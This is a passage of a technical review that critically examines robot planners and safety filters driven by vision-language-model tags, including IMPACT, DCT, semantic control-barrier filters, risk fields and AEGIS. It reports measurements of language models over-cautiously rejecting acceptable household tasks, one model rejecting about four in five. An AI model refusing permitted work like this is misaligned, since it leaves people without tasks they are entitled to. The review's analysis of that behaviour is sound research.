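Ling and colleagues built 20 simulated tabletop scenes and ran 3,200 trials in them. The scenes combined everyday objects from a standard robotics set with digital models of fragile ones, such as wine glasses and stacked bowls. Besides A*, they tested RRT, which grows a tree of random movements until one branch reaches the target, and a refined version called RRT*.

A trial counted as a success if the robot reached the target with a path cost below 10, total contact time stayed below 100 seconds, and no "unsafe" object moved 10 centimetres or more. The path cost is the sum of GPT-4o's scores for all the objects the robot touched. A person chose the unsafe objects in advance, one or two per scene.

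| Method | Reached target | Success | Contact time | Movement of unsafe objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-free RRT | 66.75% | 28.75% | 1.12 s | 6.47 cm |
| Collision-free A* | 23.33% | 15.75% | 5.14 s | 1.93 cm |
| VLM scores with RRT | 62.91% | 57.25% | 1.22 s | 7.84 cm |
| VLM scores with A*, no push direction | 58.25% | 57.50% | 5.93 s | 3.82 cm |
| IMPACT (VLM scores, A* and push direction) | 78.00% | 73.75% | 4.18 s | 2.51 cm |
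| IMPACT with all scores set to zero | – | 65.00% | – | – |
| LAPP | 50.00% | 25.00% | 9.37 s | 9.22 cm |

IMPACT succeeded most often. Setting every score to zero lowered its success rate by 8.75 percentage points, while removing push direction lowered it by 16.25. Information about where a push would send an object therefore helped more than GPT-4o's estimate of how fragile the object was. Kumar and colleagues found something similar in CaSCo, where object-specific weights helped little until the planner simulated the pushes.

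However, the two contributions overlap, because part of the value of push direction depends on the scores. With every score at zero, the software treats a wine glass and a sponge the same when it rates what a pushed object might hit. The team also did not report how A* performs with neither, which would show how much each adds alone.

Adding push direction helped mostly because the robot reached the target more often, in 78.00% of trials instead of 58.25%. Even without push direction, nearly every trial that reached the target also counted as a success. The directional map seems to have helped mainly by keeping pushed objects out of the robot's way, although unsafe objects also moved less on average.

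The scores helped the other planners too, by 12.75 points with RRT and 8.25 with RRT*. In the first version of IMPACT, which had different scenes and no directional map, the gain ranged from 1.5 points with one planner to 20.5 with another. How much a good tag helps evidently depends on the planner.

The success rates are all multiples of 0.25%, which suggests 400 trials per method, or 20 in each scene. Repeated trials in one scene are not independent evidence about new scenes. Each scene makes up 5 points of the success rate, so if every trial in two scenes went from failure to success, the rate would rise by 10 points, more than the 8.75 that the scores added.

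The team credits IMPACT with shorter contact and less movement of unsafe objects, but the RRT planners touched obstacles for less than a third as long, and collision-free A* moved unsafe objects less. The A* result is weaker evidence of safety because that planner seldom reached the target. The collision-free planners still made contact because they planned a path only for the gripper, and the rest of the arm could not always follow it without hitting something.

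### How far the success rate can be trusted

The path-cost condition relies on the scores it is supposed to test. If GPT-4o mistakenly gives a thin vase a 2, the planner will readily push the vase, and the evaluation will add only 2 to the path cost. The error therefore improves the robot's grade even though it makes the robot's behaviour worse. The condition is also hard to apply to LAPP and the collision-free planners, because they do not use the VLM's scores and the team therefore reports no path cost for them.

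A sum of scores is a poor measure of harm. A path that brushes four toy bears at 3 points each has a total cost of 12 and fails the cost condition. One that brushes a single wine glass at 8 points passes it, and counts as a success if the glass moves less than 10 centimetres.

A person picked the unsafe objects, so the list provides an independent check on GPT-4o's scores. If the vase is on the list, pushing it 10 centimetres counts as a failure whatever score GPT-4o gave it. But the list has at most two objects per scene, so only GPT-4o's scores protect other fragile objects. Movement is also only a rough measure of damage. A sturdy mug can slide 10 centimetres unharmed, while a blow that barely moves a wine glass may crack it. The contact-time condition probably never affected the results, because average contact lasted less than 10 seconds under every method and the limit was 100.

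A fairer test would have people score every object in every scene without seeing GPT-4o's answers, then calculate the path cost from their scores. Unlike a success rate, this would also show how often the VLM scores an object 5 or lower when people score it 6 or higher, or the reverse.

### On a real arm

The team then tested IMPACT and LAPP on a Franka Panda, a common research arm, in 10 scenes and 200 trials. Two depth cameras viewed each scene from the sides. IMPACT succeeded in 61% of its trials. LAPP's success rate was 49% in scenes with objects it had seen in training and 40% with new objects.

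If the trials were spread evenly, each system had 10 attempts per scene. Only two of the ten scenes contained objects new to LAPP, so the 40% would correspond to 8 successes in 20 attempts. Twenty attempts are too few to measure LAPP's performance on new objects, although the drop is consistent with the poor accuracy Xie and colleagues found for new classes. Over all ten scenes, LAPP's success rate would be about 47%, which would put IMPACT 14 points ahead.

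More training might have narrowed the gap for LAPP. Ling and colleagues adapted it to their real scenes with 25 labelled photographs, whereas Xie and colleagues had used 20 real scenes, with 20 to 30 images each, and 500 simulated scenes designed to resemble the real setting.

LAPP also had an advantage, because people told it which objects it could hit, while IMPACT had to rely on GPT-4o. LAPP's lower score therefore comes from predicting collisions poorly and ignoring what happens after contact, not from worse human tags. In one simulated scene, both systems reasonably chose to push a water pitcher, but LAPP pushed it along its own path until the pitcher blocked the way to the target.

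IMPACT's success rate was about 13 points lower on the real arm than in simulation. The team names three main causes of failure on the real arm. Sometimes part of the robot got stuck on an obstacle, as when it caught on a toy bear while reaching for a bottle of glue. Sometimes the gripper hit an object before or during a rotation. In other trials, GPT-4o's scores did not match human preferences. The team doesn't report how often each cause occurred, so it is unclear whether a better VLM or a better controller would help more.

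### Which paths people preferred

A path can meet numerical conditions and still look careless, so Ling and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of videos and asked which path was more acceptable. The two videos in each pair had the same scene and target but used different planning methods. The viewers did not know which method had produced which video and could answer "cannot decide". Each person judged 20 of the 100 simulated pairs, giving about five opinions per pair, and all 25 judged 10 pairs from the real robot.

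The team reports that people preferred the planners with VLM scores in every comparison, though not always by a large margin. With RRT, the version with VLM scores won 11 of 20 pairs, the collision-free version won 6, and 3 were undecided. If viewers had no preference, a split of 11 to 6 or wider would occur about a third of the time. An earlier study with 27 people gave a clearer result for the first version of IMPACT, which won 30 of 43 pairs against a mix of other methods.

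Both studies compared IMPACT with planners that avoid all contact or with LAPP, but neither included a planner that ignores the scores and pushes objects freely. Viewers may simply have preferred a robot that reached its target over one that failed or took an awkward route. The studies support allowing some contact, but they do not show that people agreed with GPT-4o about which objects the robot should touch.

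### Planning once, then moving

IMPACT plans the whole path before the arm moves and does not check the scene again while following it. If a pushed bottle rolls somewhere unexpected, the robot keeps following the path planned for the old arrangement. The team acknowledges this limit and says the system also needs a fairly complete view of the scene. An object hidden behind a cereal box may never receive a score. Because the gripper is empty, the costs also do not cover dangers that depend on what the robot is carrying.

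Some of the claims in the press go beyond what the experiments tested. Bovitz quotes Yiyang Ling, the other lead researcher, describing a home robot that lifts an obstacle out of a cupboard, sets it down elsewhere and then grasps the object behind it. The tested planner can only move, rotate and push, and a trial ends when the gripper comes within a centimetre of the target, so the robot doesn't have to grasp anything.

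Owalekar also says that people can trace and explain every decision IMPACT makes. Anyone can trace the path by inspecting the scores, the map and the cost of each push, but the scores themselves are harder to explain. The published prompt limits GPT-4o's output to the scores, so an engineer can see that a plastic bottle received a 6 but not whether the reason was its material, its balance or the glass beside it.

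### DCT: two tags for a robot that keeps moving

Planning only once is a bigger problem for a robot that drives through rooms, where new obstacles keep coming into view. Li and colleagues' small car-like robot replans continuously. Their planner, DCT ("direct contact-tolerant"), uses only the touchable and untouchable tags, not a scale from 0 to 10. It keeps clear of untouchable obstacles and otherwise follows a reference path as closely as it can.

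A touchable object therefore has no contact cost in DCT. If a curtain and a cardboard box are both touchable, DCT does not favor the curtain, whereas IMPACT could score them 1 and 4 and have the robot push the curtain. But DCT's VLM has to answer only a yes-or-no question. IMPACT also reduces its scores to a yes or no, with the cutoff between 5 and 6, but it keeps the differences among objects scored 5 or lower.

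Li and colleagues compared four VLMs on labelled images. They measured precision, the share of objects tagged as touchable that were touchable, and recall, the share of touchable objects that the model tagged as touchable. GPT-5 had a precision of 100%. The other three had about 75%, so they would sometimes have let the robot drive into something it should avoid. Gemini 2.5 had the highest recall, at 95.24%. Precision matters more for a household robot, because missing a touchable object only makes the robot take a detour.

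The test was small. GPT-5's published percentages are consistent with a test of 30 obstacles in which it tagged 14 as touchable, all correctly, and missed 3 other touchable ones. With 14 correct tags out of 14, a true precision as low as 77% would still be plausible. The team reasonably chose GPT-5 for its remaining experiments, but perfect precision in this test does not show that the tags are safe.

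Between VLM calls, DCT shifts its stored masks to follow the robot's movement, then compares them with new detections. The comparison uses intersection over union, the area that two masks share divided by the total area they cover. A value of 0.90 or more counts as a match, and the new outline replaces the old one. This threshold is strict enough that two identical boxes 100 pixels wide fail to match when offset horizontally by 6 pixels, because they share 94 columns and cover 106, which gives 0.89.

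As a precaution, DCT discards any stored mask without a match. But Li and colleagues also describe adding unmatched new detections, which come from the object detector rather than the VLM, to the trusted masks. Taken literally, this rule would let the robot treat an object as touchable before the VLM has checked it. It could even restore a vase that the VLM had rejected, if the detector found it again in the next image. Requiring the VLM to confirm every new mask would prevent this, but the robot would make more detours while it waits.

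In simulation, the benefit of contact was clearest when a movable obstacle left too narrow a gap to pass. DCT pushed through in 3.54 seconds, while a planner that avoids all contact failed. Li and colleagues then placed four obstacles in the robot's way and varied how many were movable. DCT succeeded in 70% of runs when all four were fixed, 90% when one was movable, and 100% when two or three were. These runs show that letting the robot push objects makes navigation easier, but they provide little evidence about fragile objects, since the obstacles were either movable or fixed. In demonstrations on the real robot, it used DCT to drive through a curtain and push a small box aside.

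DCT can correct some wrong tags while the robot is moving, which IMPACT cannot do. But relabelling an object after a failed push works only if the object stays put. A heavy crate that stops the robot is relabelled as untouchable, whereas a vase that tips over and breaks no longer blocks the way, so the robot drives on and the vase keeps its wrong tag.

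## Hazards that depend on a pair of objects: semantic safety filters and risk fields

IMPACT and DCT attach each tag to a single object, which makes sense while the robot is carrying nothing. Once it picks something up, the danger can depend on what it holds. A robot can safely carry a dry sponge over an open laptop, but a full cup of water could spill and ruin the laptop. No single score for the laptop fits both cases, because on a scale like IMPACT's, a score high enough to keep the cup away would also make the robot take a needless detour with the sponge.

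The cup can also ruin the laptop without touching it, so a contact cost w(o) does not account for this danger. The robot needs a pairwise tag, which depends on the held object, the object in the scene and their relative positions. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) generates such tags with a language model and enforces them with a safety filter.

### The constraint set for a cup of water

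The robot first builds a 3D map of the scene from about 50 to 200 colour and depth images. Software segments the images and names each object by matching it to a list of indoor categories. GPT-4o then receives the names and a short description of the scene, but no images.

The prompts cover three matters. For each object in the scene, GPT-4o judges which of 12 spatial relations to the held object are unsafe, such as "above", "under" or "around". It also judges whether the robot should take extra care near that object. A last prompt asks whether the robot may rotate what it is holding. For a cup of water and a scene that contains only a laptop, the answers are:

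- unsafe relations: {(laptop, above)}
- behaviour: {(laptop, caution)}
- orientation: {constrained rotation}

The full constraint set, S(cup of water), is the union of these sets. For the sponge, GPT-4o outputs no unsafe relations or caution requirements and leaves rotation unconstrained.

To turn "above" into geometry, the software copies the laptop's 3D points, moves the copy up beyond the robot's reach and fits one smooth shape around both. The result is a column that starts at the laptop and rises out of the workspace. The shape is a superquadric, whose surface lies where g = 1 in

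g = ( |x/a|^(2/ε₂) + |y/b|^(2/ε₂) )^(ε₂/ε₁) + |z/c|^(2/ε₁)

Here x, y and z are measured from the centre of the shape, a, b and c set its size, and the two ε values set how boxy it is. When both ε values are 1, the shape is an ellipsoid, and smaller values square off the corners. The value of g is below 1 inside the shape and above 1 outside it.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns the column into a speed limit that tightens as the robot approaches. In the formulation of Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, the safe set consists of all states where a function h is at least 0. Brunke and colleagues use h = g − 1, which is positive outside the column, 0 on its surface and negative inside. Every command must then satisfy

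ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the column α(h) is large, so h may fall quickly. On the surface α(h) is 0, so h may not fall at all. Ames and colleagues prove, under mild technical conditions, that a robot that starts in the safe set and always obeys the inequality never leaves it.

One of the functions Brunke and colleagues use is α(h) = h². For a round column 40 centimetres across, ignoring height, h is 1 when the gripper is 8.3 centimetres from the surface, and the gripper may approach at up to 7 centimetres per second. At 4.5 centimetres, h is 0.5 and the limit is 2 centimetres per second. For the "caution" tag, the team demonstrates α(h) = h²/4, which divides both limits by four. The gripper then needs at least 4 seconds to move between those two distances, instead of 1.

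The filter looks for the permitted command u that is closest to the original command u_cmd:

minimise ‖u − u_cmd‖² + rotation penalty, subject to ḣ ≥ −α(h) for every constraint

Suppose the gripper is 4.5 centimetres from the column, and a person steers it towards the column at 20 centimetres per second and sideways at 10. The filter cuts the approach to 2 centimetres per second and keeps the sideways motion, so the cup starts to move around the laptop. The real filter adjusts seven joint speeds, so its correction is less tidy. Further constraints of the same form prevent ordinary collisions and keep the joints within their limits. AEGIS, Hu and colleagues' filter, also uses a control barrier function.

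The exception is rotation, which Brunke and colleagues put in the penalty because a strict limit could leave the filter with no permitted command. The filter therefore guarantees that the cup stays away from the laptop but only penalizes tilting, which is what spills the water.

The guarantee also assumes that the robot starts in a safe state. If the robot picks up a cup standing on a closed laptop, the "above" constraint switches on when the gripper is already inside the column. In the general theory, a negative h makes −α(h) positive, which forces the robot back out. That does not work with h², which is positive on both sides of the surface, so a designer would need something like h × |h| inside the column.

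Hazards the robot has not noticed are a bigger gap. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) applies control barrier functions to mobile robots and uses a VLM to infer rules from live images, such as staying away from the area around a wet-floor sign. The method has to assume that the robot detects an unsafe region before entering it, so Ravichandran and colleagues model the chance of a missed detection and offer a probabilistic guarantee. Their hazards depend on the scene but not on what the robot is carrying.

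### Checking the language model and the filter

Brunke and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a separate dataset of more than 50 correct constraints, including objects and scenes that do not appear in their robot experiments. When they asked for all the constraints in one prompt, 29% of those GPT-4o listed were correct, and it found 78% of the correct constraints. When they used a separate prompt for each item, these figures rose to 60% and 99%.

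For every 100 real constraints, then, the single prompt would miss 22 and add about 190 unnecessary ones, while the separate prompts would miss 1 and add about 66. Two in five of the constraints from the separate prompts are therefore unnecessary. The team adjusted the final prompt until it was accurate enough on a validation set, so it may do worse on new objects. In the robot experiments, they also asked each question about a spatial relation several times and took the majority answer, which reduces random errors but not consistent ones.

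They then had a person steer a robot arm through three scenes, with five trajectories for each combination of scene and held object. The table gives the average percentage of time steps that violated at least one semantic or physical constraint. With the semantic filter, the average was 0% in every row.

| Scene | Held object | No filter | Collision filter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11% | 0% |
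| Books | Cup of water | 70% | 65% |
| Laptop and books | Nothing | 36% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59% | 42% |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65% | 51% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Cup of water | 28% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Lit candle | 50% | 50% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% |

The last column shows that whether avoiding collisions was enough depended on both objects. It was enough for the sponge among the books but not for the cup of water, and it was enough for the cup among the balloons but not for the candle or the knife.

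The experiment shows that the filter can enforce a given list on a real arm, at 45 corrections per second. The 0% violation rates are weaker evidence about the tags because, like IMPACT's path cost, they rely on GPT-4o's own answers. If GPT-4o had failed to list "above" for the laptop, the robot could have carried water over it and the violation rate would still have been 0%.

The rotation penalty also slowed the gripper's rotation. In the scene with books, its median rotation speed was 75% lower with the cup of water than with the sponge. The team does not report how far the cup tilted, which matters more for spilling.

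In a scene with 17 objects, the arm carried the sponge over the laptop at normal speed, then carried the cup slowly around it. Brunke and colleagues note on their project page that the constraints lapse once the robot puts the cup down. In a small user study, people steering the robot completed 132 bottle transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it.

The team also applied the filter to learned policies on five transport tasks in a real kitchen, where it stopped one policy from putting a metal cup in a microwave. But the filter can correct movements, not reject a task, so a robot told to put the cup there would presumably wait in front of the microwave and never finish.

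### Refusing the task or listing its hazards

*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from McGill University that makes that decision before the arm moves. The system gives a VLM the instruction and one image of the scene. If the task is dangerous whatever path the robot takes, as with the metal cup and the microwave, the VLM rejects it. Otherwise it lists the hazards that a different path could prevent.

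Each hazard consists of two objects, a description and a relation to avoid. For the instruction "move the cup of coffee next to the laptop", the VLM should return

(cup, laptop, spill hazard, avoid above)

The five relations are above, below, inside, between and collision. The VLM answers by function calling, which means it picks from a fixed set of functions and fills in the arguments instead of writing free text. It calls one function to reject the task and the others to report preventable hazards.

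The team compared this toolset with an ordinary prompt on seven models. The table gives the percentage of hazards each model missed and the percentage of acceptable tasks it rejected.

| Model | Missed, prompt | Missed, tools | Wrongly rejected, prompt | Wrongly rejected, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.0 | 7.5 | 79.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 60.3 | 25.6 | 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0 | 23.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
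| Gemini ER 2 | 13.2 | 41.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7 | 23.6 | 10.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

The toolset greatly improved GPT-4o, which had rejected four out of five acceptable tasks. It is less clearly useful for newer models. Four of the seven never rejected an acceptable task even with the ordinary prompt, and four missed more hazards with the tools than without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from missing almost none to nearly a quarter. This is a serious drawback because a missed hazard leaves the robot unprotected, although the toolset did raise the combined hazard-detection score (F1) for five of the models. The team used GPT-4o for the remaining experiments because GPT-6, the best model with the tools, cost 4.4 times as much.

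### From a hazard to a bent path

SAM 3 then produces a mask for each of the two objects, and the software uses the depth image to convert the masks into 3D points that locate them. For "avoid above", the software extends the laptop's points upwards into a pillar, much as Brunke and colleagues do. It counts the points in each cell of a 3D grid and blurs the counts, rather than fitting a geometric shape to the pillar. This gives a density ρ that is high in the pillar and fades around it.

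The controller needs a quantity that equals 1 on the surface of the hazard, so the software converts the density:

Γ = 1 + ln(ρ_ref / ρ) / κ

Here ρ_ref is the density that marks the surface, set as a fraction of the median density over the hazard's points, and κ controls how far the field reaches. With κ = 1, Γ equals 2 where the density has dropped to 37% of ρ_ref. The held cup takes up space, so the software evaluates Γ at the corners and face centres of a box around it and uses the lowest value.

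Γ then changes the robot's velocity by a method that Coulombe and Lin (2022), in *Generating Stable and Collision-Free Policies through Lyapunov Function Learning*, use to avoid solid obstacles. They split the velocity into a part that points towards the obstacle and a part that runs along its surface, and multiply each by a factor:

towards: 1 − 1/Γ  along: 1 + 1/Γ

At Γ = 5 the factors are 0.8 and 1.2, so the path bends slightly. At Γ = 2 they are 0.5 and 1.5. At the surface they are 0 and 2, so motion toward it stops and only sideways motion remains.

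This rule is awkward for a full cup because it doubles the sideways speed at the edge of the hazard, and fast sideways motion can itself spill coffee. Brunke and colleagues would slow the robot down there. A separate speed limit would solve the problem. The five relations also don't cover keeping the cup upright.

### Preventable hazards and safe variants

Sosa Guzmán and colleagues tested the system on three preventable hazards, three tasks it should reject and three safe variants. The safe variants keep the task or setting similar but remove the danger, for example by replacing the cup with a cube. An overly cautious method would reject these variants or fail to finish them.

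The table shows how often the simulated robot finished the task without entering a hazard region. The team describes running ten layouts per scene, three times each. "Instruction only" and "scene as text" use a language model that cannot process the image.

| Task | Collision avoidance | Instruction only | Scene as text | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer, plant at risk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80.0% |
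| Cup next to laptop | 10.0% | 46.7% | 6.7% | 60.0% |
| Raw steak to cutting board | 0% | 0% | 0% | 57.6% |
| Open drawer, safe | 100% | 26.7% | 3.3% | 100% |
| Cube next to laptop | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Steak, safe | 100% | 100% | 97.0% | 90.9% |

The main reported average over all six tasks is 81.4% for the full system and 51.7% for plain collision avoidance. The safe variants narrow this gap because a robot that ignores hazards scores perfectly on them. On the three preventable hazards alone, the averages are 65.9% and 3.3%.

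The full system still failed in about a third of the hazardous runs. With the steak, it completed 75.8% of runs, and about a quarter of those passed through the hazard region. Over-caution appears only in the safe version of the steak task, where the full system failed in 9.1% of runs and collision avoidance alone never failed. The failure rate was identical in all three batches, so the same layout probably failed each time.

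"Scene as text" stands in for the approach of Brunke and colleagues but lacks its separate prompts, majority vote and control barrier function. It also did badly on the safe drawer because the model failed to name the object it was supposed to open, which has little to do with judging hazards. The comparison supports showing the model an image but does not show which of the two complete systems is safer.

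Every version rejected all 96 runs of the dangerous tasks, which were microwaving a metal cup, putting a fork on a toaster and pouring soap into a drinking mug. The versions differed in how often they also rejected acceptable tasks.

| Input to GPT-4o | Preventable hazards rejected | Safe variants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 63 of 93 | 42 of 90 |
| Instruction and scene text | 83 of 93 | 58 of 90 |
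| Instruction and image | 78 of 93 | 49 of 90 |
| Instruction, scene text and tools | 24 of 93 | 30 of 90 |
| Instruction, image and tools | 0 of 93 | 0 of 90 |

Adding an image alone did not eliminate the over-caution. The tools reduced it more, perhaps because they let the model report a hazard without rejecting the task. The two zeros cover only six kinds of task, so they provide little evidence of how often the system would refuse reasonable requests in a home.

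In five runs per scene on a real arm, the system moved the cup safely every time and the steak four times. Plain collision avoidance was safe in one run out of five in each scene. The system also rejected every attempt at the fork and toaster.

### Hard boundaries and graded risk

In these two systems, the risk field acts much like the hard boundary that a control barrier function enforces. Both define a surface that the held object should not cross, at h = 0 for the barrier function and Γ = 1 for the risk field, and both restrict the object's approach more tightly as it gets closer. However, the barrier filter changes a command only when it exceeds the limit on approach speed, while the risk field alters every command a little, even far from the hazard.

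The strength of the McGill field depends on distance but not on the severity of the harm, which its hazard list doesn't record. Coffee over a laptop and coffee over a newspaper would therefore produce equally strong fields. Brunke and colleagues use two levels of caution, but these only change how fast the robot approaches the boundary, which it can never cross. If every route passes over either the laptop or the newspaper, both systems may stop, although a person would carry the coffee over the newspaper.

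A planner can make that choice if the pairwise tag is a cost. In *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation*, Lee, Guo and Kavraki (2026) use a model to give each pair six weights between 0 and 1, one for each direction from the scene object, and a distance over which the risk fades, typically 3 to 20 centimetres. The planner adds the resulting risk along the whole path to its other costs and keeps collision avoidance as a hard constraint. Because each direction has its own weight, holding a heavy tool above a glass can have a higher cost than holding it beside the glass.

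Lee and colleagues also account for shielding. A shelf between the cup and the laptop would catch a spill, so they measure distance around obstacles instead of through them, whereas the column of Brunke and colleagues would continue through the shelf. For a cup 0.3 metres above a laptop, with a weight of 0.9 and a fading distance of 0.2 metres, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a cost of about 15 when there is no obstacle between them. If a shelf is in the way and the shortest path around it is 0.9 metres, the cost drops to less than 0.001.

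Near the top of the scale, the cost almost prohibits a route. Before it is reduced for distance, the cost is 25 for a weight of 0.5 and 45 for 0.9, but about 80 for 0.95 and about 134,000 for 0.99. The second decimal of a model's answer can therefore decide whether a route is available, like the step from 5 to 6 in IMPACT. In three simulated kitchen scenes, paths planned with the field had less exposure to risk than paths that only avoided collisions. In the scenes used to compare the field with an image-based one, the team supplied the object labels and weights by hand, so that comparison tests the geometry and not the model's judgement.

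A graded tag can also end up as a hard boundary. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, estimate how safe it is to hold one object at distance d from another:

safety(d) = P(closer than d | safe handling) × P(safe | the two objects)

The first factor comes from videos of a person moving objects around other objects, and the second from a language model. If the second factor is 0.5 and the person brought the cup within 20 centimetres of the laptop 10% of the time, the safety at 20 centimetres is roughly 0.05. For planning, the team finds the distance at which safety reaches 0.1 and puts a buffer of that radius around the object. The planner treats the buffer as an obstacle.

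In 16 robot experiments, 14 raters gave these paths the top rating for safety 134 times out of 224, compared with 62 times for paths steered by a human and 13 and 14 times for two learned policies. The raters may have favored paths that stayed far from objects, which a household robot can't always do in clutter.

### How the number of queries grows

Pairwise tags take more work to produce than single tags. With separate prompts, n other objects in the scene, 12 relations and k votes on each, the method of Brunke and colleagues needs at least

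12 × k × n + n + 1

queries for one held object. The last two terms cover caution and rotation. With 16 other objects and three votes, that is 593 queries. The number grows in proportion to the size of the scene, but the robot needs a new set whenever it picks up something different. To cover every object it might pick up in a scene of 17, it would need 17 × 593, or 10,081 queries. The total then grows roughly with the square of the number of objects.

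Sosa Guzmán and colleagues avoid this growth by giving the VLM the whole scene at once and having it name only the hazardous pairs. This takes far less computation in a crowded kitchen, but the model has to identify every hazard without a prompt about each object. Brunke and colleagues found that GPT-4o missed 22% of constraints when asked to list them all together and 1% when asked about them separately. They used text prompts without images, and nobody has repeated the comparison with a current VLM. The McGill scenes are also fairly simple, so they don't show how many hazards the system would miss among 17 objects.

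Another option is to compute the weights or ratings in advance. Lee and colleagues store their weights in a database that the robot can reuse. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate about 60,000 pairs drawn from 338 kinds of household object, on a scale from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe), so the robot doesn't need to query the model while it works. The count of 60,000 roughly matches the number of unordered pairs, so the table has one rating for a cup and a laptop, whichever the robot is holding. The rating is also the same whether the cup is full or empty.

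## Objects marked as off limits: AEGIS and language-named obstacles

A forbidden object needs no weight or rating, so the main difficulty is deciding which objects to forbid. A VLM can choose them from an image, a user can name them, or the software can forbid everything except the target object.

### AEGIS: one obstacle per episode

AEGIS, which Hu and colleagues released in December 2025, uses a VLM to choose which object the robot should avoid. At the start of an episode, GLM-4.5V receives the instruction, one image of the scene and a prompt to identify the single most critical obstacle. It must answer with only a name that includes a colour and a type, such as "red milk carton", preferably from a prewritten list. Grounding DINO searches the image for an object matching that name, and the software keeps the highest-confidence box and converts its contents into 3D points.

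The software then fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the points. A second ellipsoid of fixed size encloses the gripper. To measure the gap between the two ellipsoids, the software places a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid and separates it from the obstacle's. It then tilts the plane to make its distance h from the obstacle's ellipsoid as large as possible. The largest h is the gap.

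The filter applies the control barrier inequality with α(h) = 10h, so the gripper may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second when the gap is 5 centimetres, and at up to 0.1 metres per second when it is 1 centimetre. The calculation takes about 0.36 milliseconds per step, a small fraction of the time the VLA policy needs to choose an action.

AEGIS prompts the vision-language model to name the object in the way, not the one a collision would damage most. *VLPSA*, a later paper on the same problem, describes AEGIS as choosing the obstacle most likely to cause a collision (*VLPSA*, 2026). In the kitchen scene, suppose the toy bear stands directly in the arm's path and the wine glass just beside it. The model could reasonably answer "toy bear", but the filter would then steer the arm around the bear with no constraint to keep the arm off the glass.

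### Results on SafeLIBERO

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO from 16 tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot manipulation. The tasks come from four suites called Spatial, Goal, Object and Long. Each task has two versions, one with an obstacle near the target object and one with an obstacle in the arm's path. Each version has 50 episodes, for a total of 1,600. A collision does not end an episode, so a robot can knock over an obstacle such as a milk carton and still complete the task.

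The table compares AEGIS with π0.5, the VLA policy it filters, and with OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA policy. Each cell gives the percentage of episodes without a collision, then the percentage in which the robot completed the task. In the first three results columns, the gripper could move but not rotate.

| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | AEGIS | OpenVLA-OFT, with rotation | π0.5, with rotation | AEGIS, with rotation |
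|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 12.8 / 35.8 | 15.3 / 59.8 | 75.5 / 73.3 | 8.3 / 36.5 | 14.0 / 59.3 | 68.0 / 68.5 |
| Goal | 25.0 / 22.5 | 23.8 / 54.3 | 81.5 / 75.3 | 19.5 / 24.3 | 20.0 / 60.0 | 76.5 / 82.8 |
| Object | 17.3 / 29.5 | 23.0 / 53.8 | 74.8 / 80.3 | 11.5 / 28.8 | 18.0 / 57.5 | 71.3 / 72.5 |
| Long | 5.5 / 3.5 | 12.8 / 35.8 | 79.6 / 43.8 | 6.0 / 15.3 | 16.5 / 54.3 | 59.8 / 46.3 |
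| Average | 15.1 / 22.8 | 18.7 / 50.9 | 77.9 / 68.1 | 11.3 / 26.2 | 17.1 / 57.8 | 68.9 / 67.5 |

(The paper prints 5.7% for OpenVLA-OFT's average avoidance with rotation, but its four suite results average 11.3%.)

AEGIS avoided collisions about four times as often as π0.5 alone. It also usually completed more tasks, because the unfiltered policies often knocked an obstacle in front of the object they had to pick up. The exception is the Long suite with rotation, where task success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues explain that avoiding an obstacle can push the arm into positions that are rare in the policy's training data, such as high above the table, and that the policy may then behave erratically.

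Separate rates for task completion and collision avoidance do not show how often the robot achieved both in the same episode. With averages of 68.9% and 67.5%, it could have done so in 36.4% to 67.5% of episodes. Later papers that reran AEGIS report the combined rate. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives an average of 47.2%, with suite results from 21.3% to 73.8%. *SafeDojo* (2026) gives an average of 30.5% for tasks with an obstacle in the arm's path, with task results from 2% to 90%. The two averages cover different sets of episodes, but both are well below the separate rates.

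Hu and colleagues also ran AEGIS on a real arm in two tasks with two obstacle arrangements each. They report that π0.5 hit the obstacles and AEGIS avoided them, but they show these trials on video and give no success rates.

### When the filter protects the wrong object

AEGIS includes a proof that the gripper will not hit the obstacle. The proof assumes that the VLM picked the right object and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it. If GLM-4.5V names a soup can when the milk carton is the real danger, h measures the distance to the soup can and may stay positive throughout the episode even if the gripper knocks over the carton.

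If the vision-language model names the target object as the obstacle, the filter keeps the gripper away from the object it has to pick up. A correct name can also lead to the wrong object if two cartons match it, because the filter protects whichever one the detector identifies with higher confidence.

Hu and colleagues blame most of the remaining collisions on perception, including misidentified obstacles, poor localisation and overly aggressive removal of 3D points. Results from Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, suggest that perception is only part of the problem. Their baseline resembles AEGIS but gets the true obstacle from the simulator. In the SafeLIBERO scenes with static obstacles, it still collided in an average of 20.8% of episodes, compared with 31.1% for AEGIS with rotation. The comparison is reasonable because the unfiltered policy collided at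 nearly the same rate in both studies (82.3% and 82.9%), although the two filters differ in other details. A perfect tag might therefore prevent about a third of AEGIS's remaining collisions.

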